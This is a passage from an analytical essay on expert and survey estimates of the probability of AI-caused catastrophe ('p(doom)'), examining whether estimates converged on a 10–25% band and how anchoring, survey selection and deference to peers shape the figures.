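Hinton's headline figure therefore hardly changed between June 2024 and August 2026. Axios' article on the extinction debate said that the world behind p(doom) estimates had "changed dramatically in just a year", as AI systems became more autonomous and better at hacking and AI research. Hinton's estimate may have stayed steady because he had expected this progress, or because he doesn't revise a number he regards as a wild guess.

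### Movement away from the band, and false moves into it

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the largest documented move out of the band. The volunteers' table lists him at over 80%, up from about 20% two years before. The odds he gives rose at least 16-fold, an increase of about 2.8 in log-odds, or two and a half times the width of the band.

However, the table dates Hendrycks's higher figure to December 2023, which places the 20% in late 2021. He had left the band by the end of 2023, and may have left it before Alexander published his list. If convergence is measured from the start of 2024, he stayed outside the band. The starting date still matters, because a study that began in 2021 would have to include his very large departure.

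Others changed their estimates little or stayed far below 10%. The streamer Destiny raised his estimate during a debate in February 2026, but only to 5%. In September 2026, the developer known as 15 wrote that their estimate of under 1% hadn't changed much, despite an "awesome" new proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Second-hand lists can show moves that never happened. Bardoonii (2026), in *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99% depending on who you ask*, built a search tool covering 392 podcast episodes and reported the estimates it found. The post lists MacAskill at 10–20%, which would look like a move into the band from his 3% in 2023. But the volunteers' table lists him at 1–10%, citing one of his own interviews, and that range only reaches the bottom of the band.

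The post also puts both Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, at around 20%. Kokotajlo had given 70–80% in April 2025. A fall to 20% would be one of the most striking changes on record, but the post cites no new statement from him and may have credited him with Alexander's number. It also repeats the mistake of attributing a 10% estimate to Pichai. It says Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate rose to about 70% but doesn't give his earlier figure, so he might have left the band or never been in it.

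### Where today's cluster came from

The table below sorts the people whose histories are clear enough to classify, using the strict rule that an estimate must lie entirely within the 10–25% band.

| Class | People | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Moved in | Alexander | Applies to extinction, but not to existential catastrophe in general |
| Already in | Amodei, Bengio, Christiano, Hinton, Musk, Ord | Bengio has only a 2023 figure, Musk's are undated, and Christiano's overall risk could now be above the band |
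| Moved out | Hendrycks | Left by December 2023 |
| Stayed out | 15, Aaronson, Destiny, MacAskill, Yudkowsky | Aaronson's wide range includes the whole band |

Ord is in the "already in" group because his 10% dates from 2020. Lifland, Karnofsky and Mowshowitz are missing because each lacks either an earlier or a later figure.

Most of today's cluster consists of people who were already in the band. Eight people have entries on the volunteers' table that lie wholly within it. Five of them (Amodei, Bengio, Hinton, Musk and Ord) were already there, though the evidence for Musk is weak. The other three are Buterin, Fridman and Khan. None of the eight has a known earlier headline estimate outside the band. Alexander, the only person to have moved in, isn't on that table.

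A less careful count would find five people moving into the band:

- Alexander, from 33% to 20%
- Christiano, from 50% to 15%
- Aaronson, from 2% to a midpoint of 19%
- MacAskill, from 3% to 10–20%
- Kokotajlo, from 70–80% to 20%

Of the moves that together would look like convergence from both directions, only Alexander's holds up. Christiano's disappears when his estimates are compared for the same outcome and deadline, Aaronson's depends on a midpoint he never stated, and MacAskill's and Kokotajlo's rest on a doubtful second-hand list.

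Changing the question can also move someone out of the band. In August 2025, Buterin gave about 12% for doom but at least 9% for extinction by 2050. The extinction figure could put him just below the band, although he gave both at the same time.

During the public alarm of September 2026, more people spoke out about AI risk, but few gave new probabilities. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected warnings from current and former employees of leading AI companies. Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% within a decade. Anna Wang of Anthropic wrote that such worries were common among her peers but gave no probability, and Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he didn't know his probabilities for literal extinction. Wang's and Wolfe's statements made the concern more visible, but without numbers they aren't evidence of movement towards or away from 10–25%.

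## What anonymous surveys show

Anonymous surveys include people who would not publish an estimate under their own name, but the results depend heavily on whom the organisers invite. In surveys from 2023 onwards, the median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad ranges from 5% among AI researchers to around 50% among the audience of a Harvard event.

### The 2026 summit survey

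The survey that best fits the 10–25% band also covers one of the narrowest groups of people. In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in existential risk, estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine of them let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25%, the top of the band, and the mean was 34.1%.

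The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, with a standard deviation of 24.2 percentage points. The middle half ran from 14% to 50%, and the most common answers were between 20% and 29%. At least a quarter of respondents gave a figure between 14% and 25%, but at least another quarter gave 50% or more. Nine respondents (15%) gave 70% or more. One group of answers clustered around the top of the 10–25% band, and a second, looser group was far above it.

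The question didn't mention AI, so the answers aren't strictly p(doom) estimates. Respondents also weren't all estimating the same thing. One was thinking mostly of indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. A third wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

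Respondents who expected AI to be able to automate over 90% of jobs sooner tended to give higher risk estimates. But the correlation was only −0.25, so differences over timing account for about 6% of the variation in the answers.

Critics soon objected to the sample. One said the organisers had chosen attendees partly for sharing views common in effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to existential risk. According to this critic, the organisers then told attendees to read memos by some of the most central people in that circle, polled them, and presented the results as what leaders in the field think. The critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another critic named five groups with different outlooks, including academic machine-learning researchers and the campaigners around PauseAI. An attendee replied that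 about two and a half of the five had decent representation.

An organiser acknowledged that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, and that some popular memos had promoted one of the survey's priorities, the danger of people using AI to seize power. But the organisers highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon began ranking them by attendees' votes. The organiser also thought many attendees had answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, but did not have full data.

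The complaint about the memos mostly concerned another part of the survey, which asked where the field should direct its resources. Nobody showed that the memos had changed the risk estimates. If the common reading did move people towards a shared figure, the effect can't have been very strong, because the answers still covered nearly the whole scale. Selection is the bigger problem. People who think the risk is negligible rarely build a career around it, and leaving them out raises the median and narrows the spread. The lowest answer at the summit was 5%, which was the median among AI researchers in general.

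### AI researchers in 2023

That 5% comes from a survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts in October 2023, and it doesn't seem to be driven by a worried minority. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part. The invitations didn't mention risk, and AI Impacts paid participants to make it less likely that only enthusiasts would reply. According to Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods, published in October 2025, participants who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%.

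Nearly all participants divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability for the worst category, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was 5%, and the mean was 9%. About 38% of participants gave this category at least 10%, and about one in ten gave it at least 25%. So roughly 28% gave it at least 10% but less than 25%, and 62% gave it less than 10%. The share in the 10–25% band was larger than among the named people on the volunteers' table, where it was a fifth, but this survey's mean was below the band.

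Each participant also answered one of the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment.

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes the shares in the last column as "greater than 10%" in one place and "10% or higher" in another. The second must be right. The median answer to the question about control was 10%, so more than half of the answers can't have been above 10%. The difference matters because 10% is a popular round number and the bottom of the 10–25% band.

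All three means are inside the 10–25% band, but most respondents' answers may not be. The published statistics for the first question put rough limits on the share inside the band. The median was 5% and the interquartile range was 19 points, so the upper quartile was between 19% and 24%. At most a quarter of respondents answered above that, and 47% answered at least 10%, so at least 22% were in the band. Kauk's figures for the same question imply that at least 5% answered 70% or more, so at most 42% were in the band. For the question about control, similar reasoning gives a maximum of about 26%.

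### Averages in the band, people outside it

The mean of a survey's answers can fall between 10% and 25% even if no respondent gave an answer in that range. Suppose ten people answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 50% and 70%. The median is 5%, but the mean is 15%, because the last two answers contribute 120 of the total of 150. It would be accurate to report that the group puts the risk at 15% on average, even though eight members put it below 10% and the other two put it at 50% or more.

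A single answer can change the mean substantially. If the most pessimistic respondent had said 10% instead of 70%, the mean would have been 9%. The scale used for averaging also matters, since averaging the original ten answers in log-odds and converting back to a probability gives about 6%.

The average estimate can move into the 10–25% range even as individual estimates move apart. If ten people all say 5%, and two of them later change their answers to 50% and 60%, the mean rises from 5% to 15%. Anyone who tracked only the mean would miss that a unanimous group had split.

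The AI Impacts answers are less extreme than these examples, since at least a fifth of respondents to the first question were in the 10–25% band. But here too, a long tail of high answers raised the mean. The mean was more than three times the median, and the standard deviation of 23 points was larger than the mean. Because no answer can be below 0%, a spread that wide requires some very high answers.

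If we didn't know which respondents to trust and gave each equal weight, the mean would be the natural probability to act on, but it isn't evidence that the respondents agree.

### Safety researchers before ChatGPT

People who work on AI risk had given high estimates before the summit. In May 2021, an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had two questions sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy, and research centres at Oxford and Berkeley. Forty-four replied.

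The questions asked how likely it was that the future would have drastically less value than it could have had, for one of two reasons:

- **Too little research:** humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research. The median was 20% and the mean about 30%.
- **AI that doesn't do what people want:** AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

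One respondent answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, because they thought avoiding catastrophe would take much more than technical research. Only the first answer falls within the 10–25% band. Among respondents who left comments, answers to the second question ranged from 2% to 96%.

The average depended heavily on who replied. MIRI staff's answers to the second question averaged 80%, while OpenAI staff's averaged about 21%. Excluding MIRI staff and everyone who didn't name an employer lowers the mean from about 40% to 28%.

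A 2020 survey shows that these figures are a poor guide to the views of a whole field. It covered 75 people, many from the same organisations, and found a median of 10% and a mean of 23% for an existential catastrophe due to AI. These answers were lower than in 2021, although the question included deliberate misuse of AI, which should if anything have raised them. But only one of the 43 people who named an employer was from MIRI, compared with five of 27 in the 2021 survey. The 2020 survey was also multiple choice, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%.

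The gap between medians of 10% and 30% is about 1.35 units of log-odds, wider than the 10–25% band. If the two surveys had been five years apart, readers could easily have mistaken that gap for a large change of opinion.

### Newer surveys and panels

More recent surveys confirm that results depend heavily on who is asked, even when the wording barely changes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which people forecast AI developments in 2025. Three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that machines better than people at every task would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes, whereas only 38% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey had given such outcomes a chance of 10% or more. Epoch described the forecasters, with some simplification, as junior AI professionals with views fairly common in the AI safety community.

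The Harvard audience was even further from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the first AI Impacts question and found a mean of 50.5% before the event, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. The wording differed slightly, the audience chose from ranges instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys. But the audience had chosen to attend a public event on AI risk, and this self-selection probably explains a good part of the gap.

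Expert panels tend to be asked about smaller disasters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute report, covers a survey of the institute's standing panel of AI experts between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The panel considered an AI-linked catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| If AI progress by 2030 is | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
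| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Only one of these six medians reaches the band. It is conditional on AI matching or surpassing the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and the catastrophe would leave up to 90% of people alive. The median expert gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The same panel could therefore produce a headline figure below, inside or above the band, depending on the question.

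*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts in late 2025, reports that if business continues as usual, experts saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 from 18 of 24 AI risks. Even with practical measures to reduce the danger, they put five of the risks above 10%. These figures are easy to misread because none of them is an estimate of human extinction. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, about one person in 8,000, or a financial loss above $100 billion. A global collapse of democracy and civil rights would also count (University of Queensland, 2026).

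### Whether the spread has fallen

Testing for convergence requires asking the same questions over time. Among these surveys, only the 2022 and 2023 waves from AI Impacts come close to this, because two of the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment appeared in both.

| Cause in the question | Measure | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | Mean | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| | Median | 5% | 5% |
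| | Standard deviation | 22.1 points | 23 points |
| | Interquartile range | 19 points | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI | Mean | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| | Median | 10% | 10% |
| | Standard deviation | 26.2 points | 26 points |
| | Interquartile range | 29 points | 29 points |

The spread hardly changed, although ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk appeared between the two waves. Only 149 and 162 people answered these questions in 2022, so differences of a point or less in the standard deviation could easily be chance. The 2023 wave also added four publication venues, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample.

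Answers to the question about long-run effects moved away from the 10–25% band. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

The median among summit attendees in 2026 was 25%, exactly halfway between the two medians from the 2021 survey of safety researchers. This similarity might mean that opinion in the field has been stable, or it might be a coincidence, since the surveys had different samples and asked different questions. The 2021 survey asked about particular failures with no deadline, while the 2026 survey asked about extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100.

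Whether estimates were more spread out at the summit or among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 depends on how spread is measured. The interquartile range was 36 percentage points at the summit and 19 among the researchers answering the first question. In log-odds, the summit's range was about 1.8 units. If the researchers' quartiles were 1% and 20%, which would fit the published figures, their range was about 3.2 units. Because the two groups are different populations, comparing them can't show whether anybody's views converged.

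Other surveys don't show whether estimates converged. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a 2025 survey, examines why experts disagree rather than how their disagreement changed over time. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 12% for a catastrophe of the same size as the one the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered in 2026, but unlike the panel, they weren't asked to assume slow or rapid progress. Asking the panel's experts the 2026 questions again could eventually provide a proper test of convergence.

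AI Impacts ran another wave of its survey in 2024, which may provide a better test. The questions were almost identical to those of earlier years. In October 2025, Grace wrote that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts doesn't seem to have published them yet.

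## Anchoring on figures already in circulation

Anchoring is the tendency to give an estimate close to a number one has already seen, even an irrelevant one. It might explain why several famous people give similar figures for AI catastrophe although surveys show no narrowing among researchers in general. In the usual account, people start from that number, the anchor, and move away from it only until they reach an answer that seems plausible. This leaves them at the near edge of their plausible range rather than the middle, so they adjust too little. The less they know, the wider that range is and the closer to the anchor they stop.

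*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the best-known demonstration of anchoring. Participants watched a wheel of fortune that was rigged to stop at either 10 or 65. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among participants who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

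Anyone estimating p(doom) has little to go on besides the figures already in circulation. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected to Hubinger's "greater than 10%" because nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold concluded that people at AI companies should give warnings without probabilities. Some estimates can still be less arbitrary than others, but the lack of data leaves people susceptible to anchoring on numbers they have already seen.

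Unlike the wheel's numbers, published estimates may carry information. Someone who moves towards Ord's 10% because Ord spent years on the question is deferring to him by treating his opinion as evidence, which can be reasonable. Anchoring is the influence the number would still have if it carried no information. Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell deference and anchoring apart.

### The figures people could have started from

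| Figure | Whose | Public since | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | AI researchers (median, 2016 survey) | 2017 | Extremely bad long-run outcome |
| 10% | Ord | 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within 100 years |
| 5% or 10%, depending on the question | AI researchers (medians, 2022 survey) | 2022 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment |
| 10–20% | Christiano | Spring 2023 | AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead |
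| 20% | Bengio | July 2023 | Catastrophic outcome |
| 10–25% | Amodei | October 2023 | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation |
| 10–20% | Hinton | June 2024 | Extinction |

The survey figures reached a large audience early. Grace notes that the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. But the survey figure of 5% is below the 10–25% band, so anchoring on it would have pulled estimates out of the band. Ord's 10% is the best candidate for an anchor within the band because it is the oldest figure there and easy to remember.

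At least one expert used Ord's figure openly. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, recalled an expert in its 2022 tournament who wrote that their forecasts were based on Ord's book. A superforecaster, someone with a proven record on short-term questions, replied that this was "one random philosopher's beliefs" and not evidence. This is a case of deference rather than anchoring, because the expert knowingly adopted Ord's view, but it shows that his number was in use.

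The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is a less clear case. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) cites Ord, so he had presumably seen the 10%, but he reached his own estimate by giving each premise of an argument a probability and multiplying the probabilities. When he made the report public in April 2021, he put the risk by 2070 at about 5%, and by May 2022 he had raised it to over 10%. The change brought his estimate closer to Ord's, but it could just as well reflect new thinking about the premises.

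Estimating risk by multiplying the probabilities of several premises introduces a different bias. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to call any single premise nearly certain, so that each added premise lowers the final estimate. Someone who assigns 80% to every premise will get 33% from five premises and 11% from ten. Two people could therefore both reach the 10–25% range because of how they structured their arguments, without either starting from a published figure.

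### Experiments on the public

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then gave a second estimate. One argument was a control that said only that AI might contribute substantially to music production.

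In the main poll, 65% of people kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The ten real arguments raised estimates by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Estimates fell after the argument from expert opinion, which ranked last, below even the one about music.

Anchoring would explain this. Before reading anything, participants' estimates had a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. According to a commenter on the AI Impacts blog, participants read in the argument that experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on extinction. The version in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* gives the experts' medians as "0.4% to 5%". With either wording, most participants saw a number lower than their own estimate in an argument meant to cause concern.

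Participants may instead have deferred to the experts, believing that they knew better. The commenter suspected that people first gave inflated answers and then moved towards the experts' number, since the world would look quite different if the typical person really expected a 1 in 9 chance of extinction. Chance could also have played a large part. If AI Impacts divided the main sample evenly, only about 45 people read each argument, and at the overall rate only about 16 of them would have changed their answer. A better test of anchoring would give some participants a high figure, or one they knew was random.

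The same polls contain better evidence that irrelevant numbers affect people's estimates. Some participants typed their estimate into a box, others used a slider, and others chose from buttons showing ranges. Those with buttons gave substantially lower first estimates, before seeing any argument or expert opinion. Nathan Young, who ran the polls with Grace, suggested that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem more acceptable.

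One button covered 5–25%. To calculate the average change, AI Impacts treated each button as roughly the geometric mean of its range, which is about 11% for this one. The overall median is also about 11%. If AI Impacts used the same conversion to calculate the median, that figure may reflect the choice of buttons more than any widespread belief in 11%.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect when it compared percentages with odds. It first asked 912 college graduates for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten known probabilities, including 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for dying from lightning and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president. It then asked them to give their estimate as "1 in X".

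| Extinction by 2100 from | Median as a percentage | Median as 1 in X, after examples | Reduction | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold | −13.3 |
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold | −13.6 |

In log-odds, the change for AI is about 12 times the width of the 10–25% band. But the institute changed both the format and the examples at once, and the examples probably caused much of the change. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people chose the lowest number on the list. When the researchers removed the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest of those that remained. They may have been anchored, or they may have meant that the risk was as small as any number on the list.

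The format could have pushed estimates in the same direction. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a "5% chance" as less risky than "1 in 20". Someone who thinks extinction unlikely might therefore accept 2% but find 1 in 50 alarming, and give a lower estimate. The paper also advises against comparing "1 in X" figures with different denominators, as the institute's examples did. To separate the two effects, researchers could show the same rare events as percentages, or keep the "1 in X" format but use everyday examples, such as 1 in 6 for a roll of a die.

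It isn't clear which of the two answers was closer to what people believed. Most percentages in everyday life lie between 1% and 99%, so asking for a percentage may raise the answers. Grace acknowledges the concern that AI researchers who say 5% might mean something better represented by 0.01% or 0.000001%. Lina Khan, one of the eight people with an estimate in the band, may have done this. As Karger retold it, she said she had to be an optimist and would err towards a lower risk. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she said "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." If she meant 15% as a low number, she doesn't really agree with Hinton, who gives a similar number as a warning.

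Changing an estimate after hearing another number isn't always a mistake, either. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After hearing that the chance of dying from lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the right answer is around 1 in 50,000. The institute didn't yet know whether such comparisons help on average.

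These experiments do not show that experts were anchored, because the participants were members of the public. Most of them had probably never needed to put a number on extinction, whereas many experts had an estimate before anyone asked. When Karger gave the interview in 2024, the institute had not tried the examples on experts or superforecasters. The effect on these groups would probably be smaller, but even a much smaller effect could matter. If the examples reduced their estimates 600-fold, a thousandth of the reduction seen in the public, an estimate of 5% would fall to less than 0.01%.

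### Testing anchoring on the published figures

If famous estimates acted as anchors, 10%, 20% and 25% should appear more often than other equally round numbers, and people who gave estimates later should have repeated the earlier figures. The volunteers' table allows a rough test of both. Of its 39 entries, 37 have a usable number. These entries contain 51 numbers, counting both ends of every range and ignoring words such as "over" and "about".

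| Number | Times it appears |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11 |
| 5% | 7 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 90% | 4 |
| 20% | 3 |
| 25% | 1 |

The estimates cluster clearly at 10%, but not at 20% or 25%. The only 25% is the top of Amodei's range, and 20% is less common than 50% or 90%. A preference for round numbers explains most of this without any anchoring on Ord's estimate, since 45 of the 51 numbers are multiples of five, including zero. Within the 10–25% band, the only number that isn't a multiple of five is Buterin's 12%.

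Survey respondents also favor round numbers. The medians for AI researchers in 2023 were exactly 5% or 10%, although hundreds of people answered each question and could give any number. Some questionnaires force people to round. The 2020 survey of people working on AI risk offered no options between 10% and 15%, or between 15% and 20%, so respondents could not choose Buterin's figure.

The likely anchors are all round numbers, so their repetition does little to show that people anchored on them. An unusual figure would be easier to trace. Anyone who repeated Christiano's 46%, for example, would almost certainly have got it from him, but nobody in the table gives that number.

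The evidence gives less support to the prediction about later estimates. Eighteen entries date from 2024 or later, excluding Altman and Hassabis, who gave no usable number, and Amodei, Buterin and Legg, whose figures are older than the table suggests. By then the estimates from Ord, Bengio and Amodei were all public. Only two of the 18 (Fridman and Hinton) lie wholly within the band, while eight are at 50% or more and four are below 10%. Of the ten entries with figures from 2023 or earlier, four lie within the band. Some of the 18 come from people who had given numbers before, but the later entries show no shift towards the well-known figures.

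The number 10 appears in five of the 18, including Silver's 5–10% and Hubinger's "over 10%". It also appears in four of the ten older entries, so its use hasn't grown. People may use it mainly as a convenient boundary between a small risk and a serious one.

Ord's figure also seems to have had little effect on people who were likely to know it. MacAskill, who founded the charity Giving What We Can with Ord, gave 3% in 2023, three years after *The Precipice* came out. Participants in the 2022 tournament received background material with earlier expert estimates, yet the superforecasters finished with a median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, and the AI experts with 3%. Part of the gap exists because extinction is narrower than Ord's existential catastrophe. AI researchers' median for an extremely bad outcome also stayed at 5% after Ord published.

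People can also anchor on their own earlier figures, as Alexander may have done with his 20%. This would help explain why most people in the band were there from the start. But it would discourage people outside the band from moving into it just as much, so it can't make a group converge.

Anchoring has the most trouble explaining estimates of 50% or more, which make up a third of the table and include those of eight of the 11 safety researchers. These researchers are the people most likely to have seen Ord's 10% and the surveys' 5%. The 85% that Critch and Duvenaud gave is 3.9 units of log-odds above 10%, three and a half times the width of the 10–25% band. Perhaps they started from a different anchor, such as Yudkowsky's figure of over 90%. Some answers of 50% may just express ignorance, and Irving's reflects his personal uncertainty, according to the table. But if 10%, 50% and 90% can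 all be anchors, anchoring is compatible with almost any pattern of estimates and gives no reason to expect a cluster between 10% and 25%.

The high estimates don't rule out anchoring either. Someone who estimates 85% might have said 95% if they had never heard of Ord's 10%, and we would need their estimate from before they heard it to know.

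## Deference and conformity

Geoffrey Hinton has come closer than anyone else to publishing an estimate that ignores other people's. In a June 2024 Q&A with METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, he said he actually thought the existential risk was above 50%. "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less," he added. He thought 10% to 20% was a plausible figure that took into account "the opinions of everybody I know".

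News reports nearly always give Hinton's second figure. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes only the first. Both quotations are accurate, but one puts Hinton in the 10–25% band and the other far above it.

His explanation could describe either deference or conformity. He is deferring if he treats other people's opinions as evidence and believes 10–20% after weighing them. If he still believes the risk is over 50% but gives a lower number to avoid sounding strange, he is conforming. An anonymous survey could distinguish them, because he would answer over 50% only if he were conforming. "I don't say that" sounds like conformity, but he also says he takes others' opinions into account, which sounds like deference. Deference seems the better reading, since someone trying to hide a high estimate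 would be unlikely to announce it in a recorded Q&A.

### How much weight Hinton gives to others

The simplest model of deference is a weighted average:

stated estimate = w × own view + (1 − w) × average of others

Here w is the weight a person puts on their own view, from 0 (complete deference) to 1 (no deference). Hinton didn't say what weight he used. If his own view was 55%, the people he knows averaged 10%, and he settled on 15%, the middle of his range, then w was (15 − 10)/(55 − 10), or about 0.11.

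Hinton would put 89% of the weight on other people just by counting his own opinion equally with those of eight others. One estimate of 55% and eight of 10% average exactly 15%. If he gave himself as much weight as everyone else combined, he would say 32.5%, which is above the 10–25% band.

These inputs are only illustrative, and w depends on them. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities gives a w of about 0.19 from the same three figures. The result also depends on whose estimates are averaged. If Hinton gave a weight of 0.11 to his own view of 55%, he would say about 11% if the others were at 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023, and about 27% if they were at 24%, the median of the volunteers' table.

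Hinton also has to know what the others think. According to If Anyone Builds It, he said earlier in the Q&A that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of disaster, a figure the site rejects as far too high. Using 99.999% instead of 95% for one person hardly changes a ten-person average of percentages. In log-odds, however, the two figures differ by 8.6 units, so this one mistake would raise the ten-person average by more than three-quarters of the width of the 10–25% band.

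Averaging can also give the wrong answer when people know different things. Suppose two people start at 1%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that is ten times more likely if doom is coming than if it is not. Each arrives at about 9%, so their average is also about 9%, but someone with both pieces of evidence should be at about 50%. Averaging makes more sense when people have seen the same evidence and differ only in how they judge it.

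### Agreement without new information

Averages are often more accurate than individual estimates because people's errors partly cancel out. That advantage shrinks when the estimates being averaged are already averages. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have independent impressions of 60%, 20% and 10%. Each then updates twice, each time giving half the weight to their own current figure and half to the average of the other two.

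| Stage | Ann | Ben | Cara | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent impressions | 60% | 20% | 10% | 50 points |
| After one round | 37.5% | 27.5% | 25% | 12.5 points |
| After two rounds | 31.9% | 29.4% | 28.8% | 3.1 points |

The first round may be reasonable. In the second, Ann mistakenly treats Ben's 27.5% as a fresh opinion, although her own 60% helped to produce it. She meant to keep half the weight on her own impression, but after two rounds it has only 37.5%. The three now nearly agree, although nobody has learned anything about AI since the start, and a newcomer might take their figures for three independent findings of about 30%.

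Deference can also create a cluster in the 10–25% band among people who would otherwise be outside it. Suppose one person publishes an estimate of 10%. Three others, who all privately favour 30%, then publish in turn, each giving equal weight to their own view and to the average of the estimates already published. Their published estimates would be 20%, 22.5% and 23.75%.

| Order of publication | Independent impression | Published estimate |
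|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 10% |
| Second | 30% | 20% |
| Third | 30% | 22.5% |
| Fourth | 30% | 23.75% |

All four published estimates are in the 10–25% band, although three of the four people's independent impressions are above it. The published estimates average about 19%, compared with 25% for the independent impressions. The first person's opinion has 55% of the weight in the published average instead of a quarter, because everyone who came later included it in their own estimate.

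The extreme version of this is an information cascade. Lichtenberg explains that once enough people have visibly endorsed a belief, it can be rational for later observers to ignore their own judgement and copy the group. In the weighted-average rule, w is then zero, and each new endorsement makes the consensus look stronger without adding information. Lichtenberg notes that nearly arbitrary events, such as which post an influential account shares first, can start a cascade.

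People could avoid double counting by publishing both an independent impression and an all-things-considered estimate, as Hinton did, and averaging only the independent impressions. A reader of the 2021 survey of safety researchers suggested asking for both and predicted that the all-things-considered estimates would be closer together. If so, a group could appear to converge simply because its members switched from reporting independent impressions to reporting all-things-considered estimates.

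### Whether peers deserve equal weight

Philosophers call people epistemic peers on a question if they have equally good evidence and are equally good at judging it. In a well-known example from the philosopher David Christensen, two friends at a restaurant each calculate every diner's share of the bill in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. If they are usually equally reliable, neither has a good reason to trust an answer more just because it is their own. According to the equal weight view, each should become about as confident in the friend's answer as in their own.

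This argument is fairly strong for AI catastrophe, because nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. Hinton knows a great deal about neural networks, but so do many people who put the risk far below 50%. To keep his own figure, he would need a reason to think that the mistake was theirs and not his.

Critics of equal weight, such as the philosopher Thomas Kelly, reply that the original evidence still counts after the disagreement comes to light. If the first friend added up the bill correctly, that friend had the better reasons, and moving halfway towards a wrong answer disregards some of them. Similarly, if the arguments for a risk above 50% are sound, Hinton made his estimate worse by lowering it to 15%. But the friend who made the mistake feels just as sure of having added correctly.

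It's also hard to say who counts as a peer. Adam Elga, who defends equal weight, points out that people who disagree about a complicated question usually disagree about many related ones. Someone who expects superintelligence to be distant and easy to control disagrees with Hinton at nearly every step of the argument. To Hinton, that person has made a series of mistakes and may not be a peer. The other person can say the same of Hinton, so both can accept equal weight in principle without changing their estimates.

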